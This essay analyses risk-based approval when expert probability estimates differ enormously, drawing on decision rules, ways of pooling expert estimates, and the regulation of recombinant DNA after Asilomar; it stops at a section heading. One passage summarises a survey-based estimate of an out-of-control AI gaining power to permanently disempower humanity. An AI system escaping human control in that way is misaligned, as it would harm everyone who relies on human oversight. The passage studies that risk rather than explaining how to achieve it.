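# Risk-based approval when the probability of harm is barely known: pathogen research and AI

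## Risk-based approval and the probability it needs

Under risk-based regulation, the strictness of the rules depends on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Governments regulate medicines, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft this way. Since the 1970s, scientists and officials have also tried to apply it to laboratory work on dangerous microbes. More recently, developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to try a similar approach for AI models that might help a person cause mass harm. Risk-based regulation needs a usable probability. Engineers can get one for an airliner largely by counting failures. For an altered virus that nobody has made yet, or an AI model that nobody has trained, officials have to ask experts, whose estimates can differ by factors of hundreds to millions.

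Under risk-based approval, an assessor estimates the risk of a proposed activity, such as a research project or a new chemical plant. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The regulator compares the estimate with an approval threshold and allows the activity if the estimate is below it. If the estimate is above the threshold, the regulator refuses the activity or requires extra safeguards, such as stronger containment. It may then approve the activity if a new estimate that accounts for the safeguards is low enough.

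### Two forms of the limit

Some regulators fix a tolerable risk in advance. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives limits for a person's annual risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for all but exceptional groups of workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. Below a guideline of 1 in a million, HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Between the upper and lower limits, it treats a risk as tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Above the upper limit, it normally treats the risk as unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits.

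HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, which seems right because this limit applies a political judgement about one place to other sites.

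The other form of the limit takes the benefit into account. Let B be the benefit of approving the activity, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p the probability that it does. The expected harm is p × L. Approval is worth it, on average, as long as p × L is smaller than B, and the two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = B/L

Suppose a project would bring benefits of £20 million, but an accident would kill 10,000 people. HSE's 2001 benchmark for the value of preventing one death was about £1 million, so L is £10 billion and p* is £20 million divided by £10 billion, or 1 in 500. If the assessor puts the probability of the accident at 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is £2 million and the project passes. At 1 in 200, the expected harm is £50 million and it fails. It could then pass with a containment system that cuts the probability tenfold, to 1 in 2,000, unless the system costs so much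 that it cancels out the benefit.

Both forms have problems. HSE notes that fixed limits often push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, while pure cost-benefit reasoning sets no upper limit on the risk that anyone may have to bear. Catastrophes pose a further difficulty, because the worse the harm, the smaller the probability that the assessor has to get right. In the formula, if the benefit stays at £20 million but the accident kills 10 million people, p* drops to 1 in 500,000.

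### Hazards with long records

For many hazards, the probability of harm can be estimated from past records. HSE reports that the fatality rate for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, and that the public's annual risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000 in the late 1990s. Comparing those rates with 1 in 1,000 or one in a million requires no expert opinion. Air travel has similar records, because investigators examine crashes and the number of flights provides the denominator.

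Drug regulation shows what must be in place before harms can be counted. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that regulators who worry that a new drug may damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how it affects the patient. They don't know the probability of damage at a given dose, and clinical trials are designed to produce enough cases to estimate it. Carpenter and colleagues add that medicine needed more than a century to build the diagnostic tools, shared vocabulary and reporting systems that make drug harms countable.

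The smaller the threshold p*, the more disaster-free projects a regulator needs to show that the risk is below it. If each project has a probability p of disaster, the chance that N projects all avoid one is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. That chance falls to about 5% when N reaches 3/p. So to be reasonably confident, from a clean record alone, that the true probability is below 1 in 500, a regulator needs about 1,500 comparable projects without a disaster. For 1 in 500,000, it needs about 1.5 million. No field of high-consequence biology has had close to that many, and ten or fifty years without a disaster are compatible with probabilities on either side of such a threshold.

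Engineers can partly get round this by estimating the probability of a rare accident, such as a reactor meltdown, from the failure rates of parts like pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. If a plant's main cooling pumps fail once in 100 years and its shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts, multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1 in 10 million a year that both fail. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and one fire or one tired operator can disable both systems. Even so, the analyst has data from tested parts. HSE approves of the method but warns that past accidents may mislead if the sample is too small, the period is too short or the technology has since changed, and it advises against deciding on the numerical estimate alone.

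### Capability and harm are separate unknowns

For new kinds of hazard, the missing probability usually has two parts, the probability that the dangerous capability exists or will be created and the probability that harm follows if it does. In virology, the capability might be a flu strain that spreads through the air between mammals. Harm would require that the strain escapes from the laboratory or someone misuses it, and that an epidemic follows. In AI, the capability might be a model's ability to give a novice real help with a weapon. Harm would require that someone who wants the weapon gets access to the model, succeeds at everything the model cannot do, and is not stopped.

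The probability of harm by this route is the product of the two:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, given the capability)

People often argue as if evidence on the capability settled the product. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object to this habit in their own field. Published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do, they observe, and capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate rather than its result. (Hence the difference between a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, and a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm.)

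Suppose experts put the probability of the capability between 10% and 90%, and the probability of harm given the capability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The product then lies between 1 in 10 million and about 1 in 1,100, a 9,000-fold range. If a perfect experiment proved that the capability exists, the range would run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The experiment would be informative, but the regulator would still face a thousandfold disagreement, because the experiment can't resolve how likely the capability is to cause harm, which depends on accidents, motives and luck.

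Regulators sometimes fill one of the gaps with an assumption. HSE gives the example of a chemical that may or may not cause cancer. If the regulator assumes that exposure will cause cancer, it can carry out an ordinary assessment and set very strict controls. This approach is cautious and workable, but its probability is a policy choice, and nobody should later read it as a finding.

### How experts produce a probability

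When data are lacking, the usual substitute is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. The organisers first choose the experts, ideally from several disciplines and with differing views. They then turn the worry into a question with a definite answer, such as how many people a given cause will kill by a given date under given safeguards. Often they break the question into steps, so that the virologist judges transmissibility and the safety engineer judges leaks. Each expert reads the same evidence and gives a best guess and a range, for instance from a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below to a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. In some procedures the experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers. In others they also answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers,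 so that the organisers can check their calibration. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the things she gives a 10% probability turn out true. Finally, the organisers combine the answers, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to experts who did well on the test.

Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of elicitation for AI, with calibration and an explicit statement of the uncertainty. It is better than informally asking a single expert. But calibration needs test questions with answers that somebody can check, and experts who do well on those may not be good at estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event that has never happened. HSE similarly says that when nobody can test rival models, confidence depends on how the organisers chose the experts and dealt with their biases. That is confidence in the procedure, and even a good procedure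 may find that the experts disagree widely.

### Risk, uncertainty and near-Knightian decisions

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight complained that the word "risk" covered two different things, only one of which was "a quantity susceptible of measurement". He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty", the name economists have since used when the probability is missing. Knight wanted to explain business profits. He reasoned that a firm that knows its chance of loss can treat losses over many ventures as one more cost, like rent, and competition will then eliminate its profit, so profit can exist only where nobody can measure the chance.

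Writers on regulation have borrowed the distinction. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under ignorance, they do not even know what might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues think that advanced AI partly involves ignorance, since nobody has thought of many of its possible harms. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, goes further and concludes that risk management is unsuitable for generative AI because it assumes a knowledge of outcomes that nobody has. This is hard to dispute for harms that nobody has imagined. But people have described laboratory leaks and AI-assisted epidemics in some detail, and the dispute about those is over their probability.

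Some economists deny that Knight's distinction is real. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but it is doubtful that anybody would act on it. Sunstein's reply seems to me decisive for a regulator.

 

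Friedman's argument shows that a probability estimate is always available, but an applicant whose project the regulator has refused will want to know why the decision should rest on that estimate rather than a rival expert's.

Knowledge of a probability comes in degrees. Sunstein calls uncertainty "bounded" when people know only that the probability lies within some range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a known probability, or risk, and a range of 1% to 99% is close to Knight's pure uncertainty, which Sunstein considers rare in regulation.

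Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American research organisation RAND, applies the term where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement about value changes the threshold p*. Someone who counts the loss as ten times larger has a p* ten times smaller, so two people may agree on the probability of harm and still reach opposite verdicts.

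Most of the hard cases in pathogen research and AI fall short of Knight's definition, because experts do give probabilities when asked. A narrower term fits them better. A decision is near-Knightian when experts give probabilities, but these spread so widely around the threshold that the decision turns on whose are used or how they are combined. The definition is relative to a decision, and the width of the spread alone does not determine whether a case meets it. The two projects from the earlier example, with break-even probabilities of 1 in 500 and 1 in 500,000, show why:

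| Range of expert probabilities | Spread | Verdict if p* is 1 in 500 | Verdict if p* is 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 1,000-fold | Approve | Approve |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000-fold | Approve | Depends on the expert |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10-fold | Depends on the expert | Refuse |

Even a thousandfold disagreement about the probability of harm doesn't affect the decision if all the estimates fall on one side of p*, but a tenfold disagreement can leave it unresolved if they fall on both. Sunstein illustrates the first case with a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. His reassurance that regulators mostly face manageable ranges is less comforting, because one of his examples is a catastrophe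 with a probability between 1% and 5%. That range is narrow by the standards of this field, yet it doesn't settle the decision if p* is 2%.

Combining the experts' estimates does not necessarily help, because two standard ways of pooling them can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose p* is again 1 in 500, and one expert puts the probability of harm at 1 in 100 while the other puts it at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, so the regulator refuses. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 1 in 10,000, so the regulator approves.

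## What a wide range of probabilities does to an approval threshold

A hypothetical laboratory wants a licence for one year's work on a dangerous virus. The work would bring a benefit B of 1, in whatever unit the regulator chooses, and a serious accident would do harm L of 1,000, so the break-even probability p* is 0.001. Experts put the probability of an accident during the year anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.01. Refusing the licence has a value of 0 whatever the probability. Granting it has an expected value of 0.999 at the lowest estimate (1 minus an expected harm of 0.001) and −9 at the highest (1 minus an expected harm of 10).

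*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in decision theory, counts one option as objectively better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. Approval would meet this standard if every expert's estimate were below 0.001, and refusal would if every estimate were above it. Here the estimates fall on both sides, so neither option meets the standard and the regulator needs another rule. Theorists have proposed several since about 1950, but these rules lead to different decisions about this laboratory.

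### Deciding from the two ends of the range

Under the maximin rule, the regulator picks the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is −9 for granting the licence and 0 for refusing it, so the regulator refuses.

If the worst case means the worst outcome, the licence's worst case is the accident itself, a net loss of 999, and the regulator would have to refuse anything that could conceivably go wrong, even at odds of one in a trillion. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a milder version of the rule, for a decision maker who has a set of probabilities and too little information to choose among them. She judges each option by its lowest expected value under any probability in the set. The −9 is one such value. A project passes this test if even the highest estimate of the probability of harm is below p*.

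Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain a puzzle from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they prefer the urn with the known mix. No probabilities fit these choices. If the player prefers the known urn for red, red must have a chance below one half in the unknown urn. The same reasoning applies to black, but the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg reports that a number of reasonable and sophisticated people, including L. J. Savage, kept to their choices after thinking the conflict over, although the choices violate Savage's own axioms.

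The milder form of the maximin rule reproduces the pattern. If the player thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $40, against $50 for the known urn, so the rule favours the known urn. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for a quality that depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far people agree. One sign of ambiguity is that people's expectations differ widely, as they do in near-Knightian decisions.

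People's dislike of betting on unknown odds is a weak basis for licensing decisions. If a regulator takes its set of probabilities from a panel of experts and refuses approval when any estimate is above p*, the most alarmed member has a veto. A larger panel is more likely to include someone whose estimate is above p*, so a regulator that consults fifty experts will refuse more often than one that consults five, even though it has investigated more thoroughly.

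The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives a fixed weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that this is one of a family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. Hurwicz gave a first, clumsy characterisation of that family in a discussion paper at the end of 1951, and Kenneth Arrow later seems to have helped him tidy up the characterisation. In the example, the licence scores −9w + 0.999(1 − w), which is above zero only if w is below 0.0999. The facts about the laboratory don't determine w, so two officials who have read the same reports can disagree, with one approving the licence at w = 5% and the other refusing it at w = 20%. Letting the weights vary with the size of the two extremes, or with the ratio between them, produces more rules of the same kind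 but no way to choose between them.

Savage proposed his own rule, minimax regret, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is how much less an option yields than the best option would, given the true probability of harm. Under this rule, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from refusing is 0.999, if the lowest estimate is right, and the largest from approving is 9, if the highest is right, so the regulator refuses.

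For a yes-or-no choice the rule has a simple form. Write l and h for the lowest and highest probabilities, with p* somewhere between them. The largest regret from refusing is B − lL, and the largest regret from approving is hL − B. The regulator approves if

hL − B < B − lL

which rearranges to

(l + h)/2 < B/L = p*

This test compares the midpoint of the range with p*, as does Hurwicz's rule with w at one half. The midpoint here is 0.0050005, about five times p*. When a range covers several powers of ten, its midpoint is close to half the highest estimate, and the low estimates barely affect it. If the most optimistic expert changed her answer from one in a million to one in a trillion, the midpoint would fall by only about one part in 10,000.

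Savage thought that maximin was "ultrapessimistic" when applied to income, but that minimax regret was not. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disagrees and gives an example in which the rule is ultrapessimistic for regret but not for income. When the range of probabilities is wide, the two rules differ little in practice. Maximin leads to refusal if the highest estimate exceeds 0.001, and minimax regret if it exceeds about 0.002.

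Minimax regret has an odder defect. Ellsberg noted that people who decide by regret cannot keep to one complete ranking of their options, and the laboratory example shows how this could happen. Suppose the applicant also submits a larger project, as an alternative to the first, with a benefit of 20, a loss of 4,500 and the same range of probabilities. The larger project is worth about 20 under the lowest estimate and −25 under the highest. The largest regret is now about 20 for refusing both, 25 for approving the larger project and 19 for approving the original one. The regulator must therefore approve the original project, which it would refuse if it were the only one submitted, because of an alternative it doesn't want, and applicants would quickly learn to submit such alternatives.

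### Averaging the experts

A panel's chair may prefer to average the range instead of using decision theory. The two standard averages again lead to opposite decisions. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 0.005, which fails, and the geometric mean is 0.0001, which passes. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the larger number, while the geometric mean gives equal weight to each factor of ten in either direction. The geometric mean falls below p* because the range extends a thousandfold below p* and only tenfold above it.

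The table shows how high the most pessimistic estimate could go, with the lowest fixed at 0.000001, before the project failed.

| Rule | Number compared with p* (0.001) | Decision | Project passes while the highest estimate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.01 | Refuse | 0.001 |
| Minimax regret, or arithmetic mean of the ends | 0.005 | Refuse | 0.002 |
| Hurwicz, 20% weight on the worst case | 0.002 | Refuse | 0.005 |
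| Hurwicz, 5% weight on the worst case | 0.0005 | Approve | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean of the ends | 0.0001 | Approve | 1 |

The last row is alarming because the regulator would approve the project even if one expert were 90% sure of a serious accident, as long as another put the probability at one in a million. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which helps a little. The project then passes until the pessimist's estimate reaches 50%.

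The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, in that it depends on which experts the regulator consults. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.001. If nine experts say 0.000001 and one says 0.01, the mean is just over 0.001 and the regulator refuses. If it consults one more expert who says 0.000001, the mean drops to about 0.0009 and it approves, although nobody has learned anything new about the laboratory.

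The choice of average has mattered in at least one real dispute. The Future Fund, a grant-making body, had put the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI at 15% and said that a figure of 3% would change its plans. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the fund's essay contest, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would lead to an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The essay then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, while the simple average, according to the essay, was roughly in line with the fund's 15%. The fund's 3% figure therefore fell between two averages of the same simulations.

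The gap comes from multiplying the probabilities, because one low answer shrinks the product and no high answer can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it there. About half the simulations came out below 3%, while roughly one in twenty came out at 50% or more, and those few raise the simple average. The author concludes that "means are misleading" and that people who study AI risk overestimate it. The first claim is a fair warning about what an average hides, but the second doesn't follow for anyone who has to weigh expected harm, because the few very dangerous simulations are part of the expectation. The simulations also mix different people's answers at random. If some respondents tend to be pessimistic at every step, this mixing makes results at both extremes rarer than they would be if each person's answers were kept together.

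### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the regulator needs none of these rules, because uncertainty about a probability is simply more uncertainty. On this view, the regulator should weight each possible value of p by how likely it is and take the mean. As L is fixed, the expected harm is L times that mean, so the decision depends only on the mean, however wide the spread. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) is a main source of this position, whose adherents he called "personalistic Bayesians". In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) notes that a single, very spread-out probability distribution is compatible with the weaker form of the precautionary principle, which requires only that regulators not wait for full scientific certainty.

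Given a distribution over the probability of an accident, the Bayesian is right to use its arithmetic mean. If half of 10,000 laboratories have an accident probability of 0.01, the other half have 0.000001, and nobody can tell them apart, about 50 will have an accident. That is 1 in 200, which is the arithmetic mean. Someone using the geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, would have expected one accident.

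The difficulty is getting the distribution. Quantities that are uncertain by large factors are often modeled with a lognormal, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Suppose the regulator fits one so that the middle 90% runs from 0.000001 to 0.01. The median is then 0.0001, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is 2.8. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), which here is about 50, so the mean is about 0.005. This is above the threshold, so the regulator refuses, even though the distribution gives a 79% chance that p is below it.

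Almost nine-tenths of that mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which lies above anything the experts said. Some of it even comes from values greater than 1, which a lognormal allows but which can't be probabilities. Without those, the mean is about 0.0035. If the regulator also drops everything outside the experts' range and rescales the rest, the mean falls to about 0.0007 and the project passes. The refusal therefore depended on the least supported part of the distribution. If the regulator instead keeps the experts' range but spreads its belief evenly over the four powers of ten, the mean is 0.0011 and the project is narrowly refused. The experts' answers are compatible with all of these distributions, and choosing between them would require data on very rare accidents.

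Ellsberg quotes Savage as admitting that people feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others, and that no device he knew of, including his own theory, made this notion of being unsure less vague. A Bayesian can reply that the regulator has to act anyway, and that approving or refusing commits it to a mean on one side of the approval threshold p*. But the regulator wanted the mean in order to decide whether to approve. Ellsberg thought the Bayesian method unquestionably appropriate for someone willing to base a decision on one definite distribution. An official who picked the lognormal because the software offered it would find it hard to justify to an applicant why the decision rests on that distribution.

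### Approving a tenth

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski prefers working with bounds to filling gaps in knowledge with assumptions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. He also thinks planners often go wrong by treating the choice as yes or no.

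Manski gives the example of an invented disease, x-pox, that will infect everyone and kill everyone it infects. There are two treatments, but only one works. Nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive. Manski says one can reasonably argue for either policy. But if the infection comes in two waves, dividing the first wave of patients between the treatments reveals which one works, and the agency can save everyone in the second.

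Applied to shares instead of yes-or-no choices, minimax regret always gives a mixture when the better option is unclear. Suppose 100 laboratories like the invented one apply, and the regulator licenses a share s of them. If the lowest estimate is right, its regret per laboratory is 0.999 × (1 − s), for the benefits it gave up. If the highest is right, its regret is 9s. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

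s = (p* − l)/(h − l) = 0.000999/0.009999 ≈ 0.1

So the regulator licenses ten laboratories. Its largest regret is then 0.9 per laboratory, against 0.999 if it refuses them all and 9 if it licenses them all. That is only slightly better than refusing them all, and Manski's stronger argument is that the regulator learns from the ten. In his example, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 grades of high school on average, and a new programme could bring that average to anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme in the first year. As results narrow the bounds, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Manski's *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007) suggests that regulators allow limited sales of a new drug while long trials continue, and more sales as the evidence improves. His *Status Quo Deference and Policy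 Choice under Ambiguity* argues that a regulator that always keeps to the status quo may prevent society from finding out what an innovation is worth.

One practical objection to this is that ten laboratories would get a licence while ninety identical ones would not, and people usually expect the law to treat like cases alike. Manski answers that random tax audits and draft lotteries already treat like people differently, and that everyone faces the same odds beforehand. He concedes in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) that the argument for a mixture can fail where fixed costs are large, as they might be for a high-containment building.

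Partial approval has a more serious problem when one accident could harm everyone. In the x-pox story, splitting the treatments guarantees that half the population survives, because the wrong treatment kills only the people who receive it. Licensing ten laboratories out of 100 gives no such guarantee, because an epidemic from one of the ten would also harm the towns around the ninety that the regulator turned down. Manski makes the same point about carbon emissions. A government can vary its rules between emitters, but it cannot confine the effects to the emitter, because "we inhabit one Earth". Partial approval would still make an epidemic less likely. If each laboratory has a 0.01 probability of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 63% with 100 laboratories and just under 10% with ten.

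When the hazard is a piece of knowledge, licensing fewer laboratories may not even reduce the probability of harm. If the danger is that someone misuses a result that any of the laboratories would publish, a regulator that licenses ten of them still accepts nearly all of the risk.

### How much experience it would take

The regulator would also learn slowly from the ten laboratories. Even if the highest estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that they have no accident in the year, so the regulator could infer very little from a year without one.

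A regulator needs about 3/p accident-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below p, a result known as the rule of three. To show that it is below 0.0001, the geometric mean in the example, the regulator would need about 30,000 laboratory-years without an accident, which would take 100 laboratories 300 years.

The regulator needs less evidence just to reach a decision. If it treats the 95% limit as the new top of the range, that limit must fall to 0.001 under maximin, which takes 3,000 laboratory-years, or to about 0.002 under minimax regret, which takes 1,500. The pessimists' figure of 0.01 is the easiest to test, since 300 clean laboratory-years would count heavily against it. A Bayesian who initially gave equal weight to the highest and lowest estimates, and none to anything between, would approve after about 220. Approval comes this early because the Bayesian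 ignores intermediate values such as 0.003, which is three times the threshold but still gives a laboratory an even chance of a clean record that long.

All these figures assume that the trials are comparable and that laboratories report their accidents. Thirty years of work on ordinary strains is weak evidence about a strain with new properties. A single accident raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, or from 3,000 laboratory-years to 4,700 in the maximin case. Waiting for a long enough record is also dangerous, because if the highest estimate is right, the first accident will come after about 100 laboratory-years on average, long before the record could justify approving the project.

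### When a study is worth doing

Research may be quicker and safer than waiting, but its value to the regulator depends on whether any likely result would change the decision. A study that raised the lowest estimate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 would shrink the disagreement tenfold but change no decision in the table. If a study lowered the highest estimate to 0.0005, the whole range would be below p*, and the regulator would approve under any of the rules. Evidence that the probability was at least 0.002 would put the whole range above p*, and the regulator would refuse under any of them. A study that leaves p* within the range can still be useful to a regulator that has committed to one rule. If the highest estimate fell to 0.0015, for example, the regulator would approve under minimax regret but refuse under maximin.

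To the Bayesian with equal belief in the two extremes, such a study is worth at most about 0.5, half the benefit of the licence. Without a study, she refuses and gets 0. A perfect study has a 50% chance of showing that the lowest estimate is right, in which case she approves and gains 0.999. A limit of 0.5 is low, but it covers only one laboratory for one year. If the answer held for 100 laboratories for ten years, the limit would be about 500, and a regulator that left each applicant to pay for its own evidence would get too little of it.

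Research is likely to be most informative on the step in the argument where optimists and pessimists differ most. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* tries to identify that step among its six by comparing the survey answers used in simulations with a total risk below 3% to those used in simulations above 35%. Nearly all respondents expected strong incentives to build powerful AI, so the paper treats more research on that step as uninformative. The answers differed much more on whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to overcome human control, and the paper recommends studying that. The ranking rests on 42 people's opinions, but the method can be applied to any hazard that assessors break into steps.

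In Kaivanto's model, whether a regulator should wait for more evidence depends on how the expected loss from wrongly allowing an innovation compares with the expected loss from wrongly blocking it. The regulator should block the innovation at once if the loss from wrongly allowing it is far larger, approve it at once if that loss is far smaller, and wait and monitor in between. The width of this middle zone depends on how well the available science can distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. If it cannot distinguish them at all, the zone vanishes and the regulator should decide by comparing the two expected losses alone. Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited length and scale, to keep the possible losses small enough for waiting to make sense.

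A regulatory sandbox, or limited trial, works for a hazard that stays inside it. But if researchers have to make an altered virus to find out how dangerous it is, the study could itself cause an accident, and keeping the trial small wouldn't limit the harm. The regulator would then have to decide whether to approve the study using the same range of estimates the study was meant to narrow.

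## Recombinant DNA: matching containment to estimated risk, from 1975 to the 2026 draft rules

Molecular biologists faced this circular problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the product recombinant DNA. To copy it, a researcher attaches the foreign gene to a vector, a carrier such as a small ring of bacterial DNA, and puts both into a host cell. The usual host was K12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of the scientists worried that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and harm people. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the debate, asking how anyone could find out without experimenting and so "without taking a minimum of risk".

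In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The following February, researchers from the United States, Europe and elsewhere met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end.

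### Four levels and no probability

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, under containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference organisers, who wrote the statement, expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and to improve with knowledge. Until then, researchers would use four levels of containment.

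| Level | When it applied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests that it is not appreciably more harmful | DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes a known dangerous product |
| Moderate | There is "a probability" of creating something that could cause significant disease or ecological disruption | DNA from mammals and birds |
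| High | The harm could be severe | Some work with organisms that already cause disease |

At the minimal level, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. A high-risk laboratory had airlocks, showers at the exit and lower air pressure than its surroundings, and it treated its waste. Berg and colleagues also thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying DNA that came from highly dangerous microbes or contained toxin genes.

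Berg and colleagues had no accident data to work from. They blamed the difficulty of estimating the risks on "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest themselves". Instead, they relied on comparisons with familiar things. They ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. If two bacteria already swapped genes in nature, joining their DNA in a laboratory probably added little risk. For the strictest precautions, they used a type of facility designed for highly infectious microbes.

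Comparisons like these rank experiments by risk, but they don't show how dangerous any of them is. The ranking would be the same whether the chances of harm at the four levels ran from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The same precautions would be mostly a waste of money in the first range and recklessly weak in the second. The definitions also mixed probability with severity. An experiment could be "moderate" because it had some probability of doing significant harm, or "high" because the harm could be severe, however unlikely.

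The best idea at Asilomar was biological containment, which meant using hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It made the missing probability matter less. Berg and colleagues thought it could improve safety by many orders of magnitude. Suppose experts put the chance of an outbreak from some experiment between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, and the break-even probability p* is 1 in 500,000. Approval then depends on which expert is asked. If a weakened host cuts the chance 100,000-fold, the range becomes 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 billion. Every expert would then approve, even though they disagree as much as before, because the whole range is below p*.

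Researchers can also measure how long a weakened bacterium survives, which is much easier than measuring the chance of an outbreak. Berg and colleagues insisted that weakened strains be rigorously tested before researchers relied on them. But such tests cover only the conditions researchers think to try. In the same statement, Berg and colleagues conceded that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them.

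The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into rules. Its advisory committee first met the day after the conference closed, and NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each type of permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to the very strict P4, and a matching level of biological containment. The drafters considered the hazard estimates speculative, so they set containment high and planned to lower it only when they had substantial new information. The rules formally bound only scientists and institutions with NIH grants, but other federal agencies soon required them too, and companies followed them voluntarily.

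*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes a February 1976 meeting of a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. The committee concluded that estimates of the risk rested more on conjecture than on solid evidence. It therefore saw no reason to write separate European rules and proposed adopting the American ones, which it regarded as the upper limit of strictness.

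### Britain multiplies three guesses

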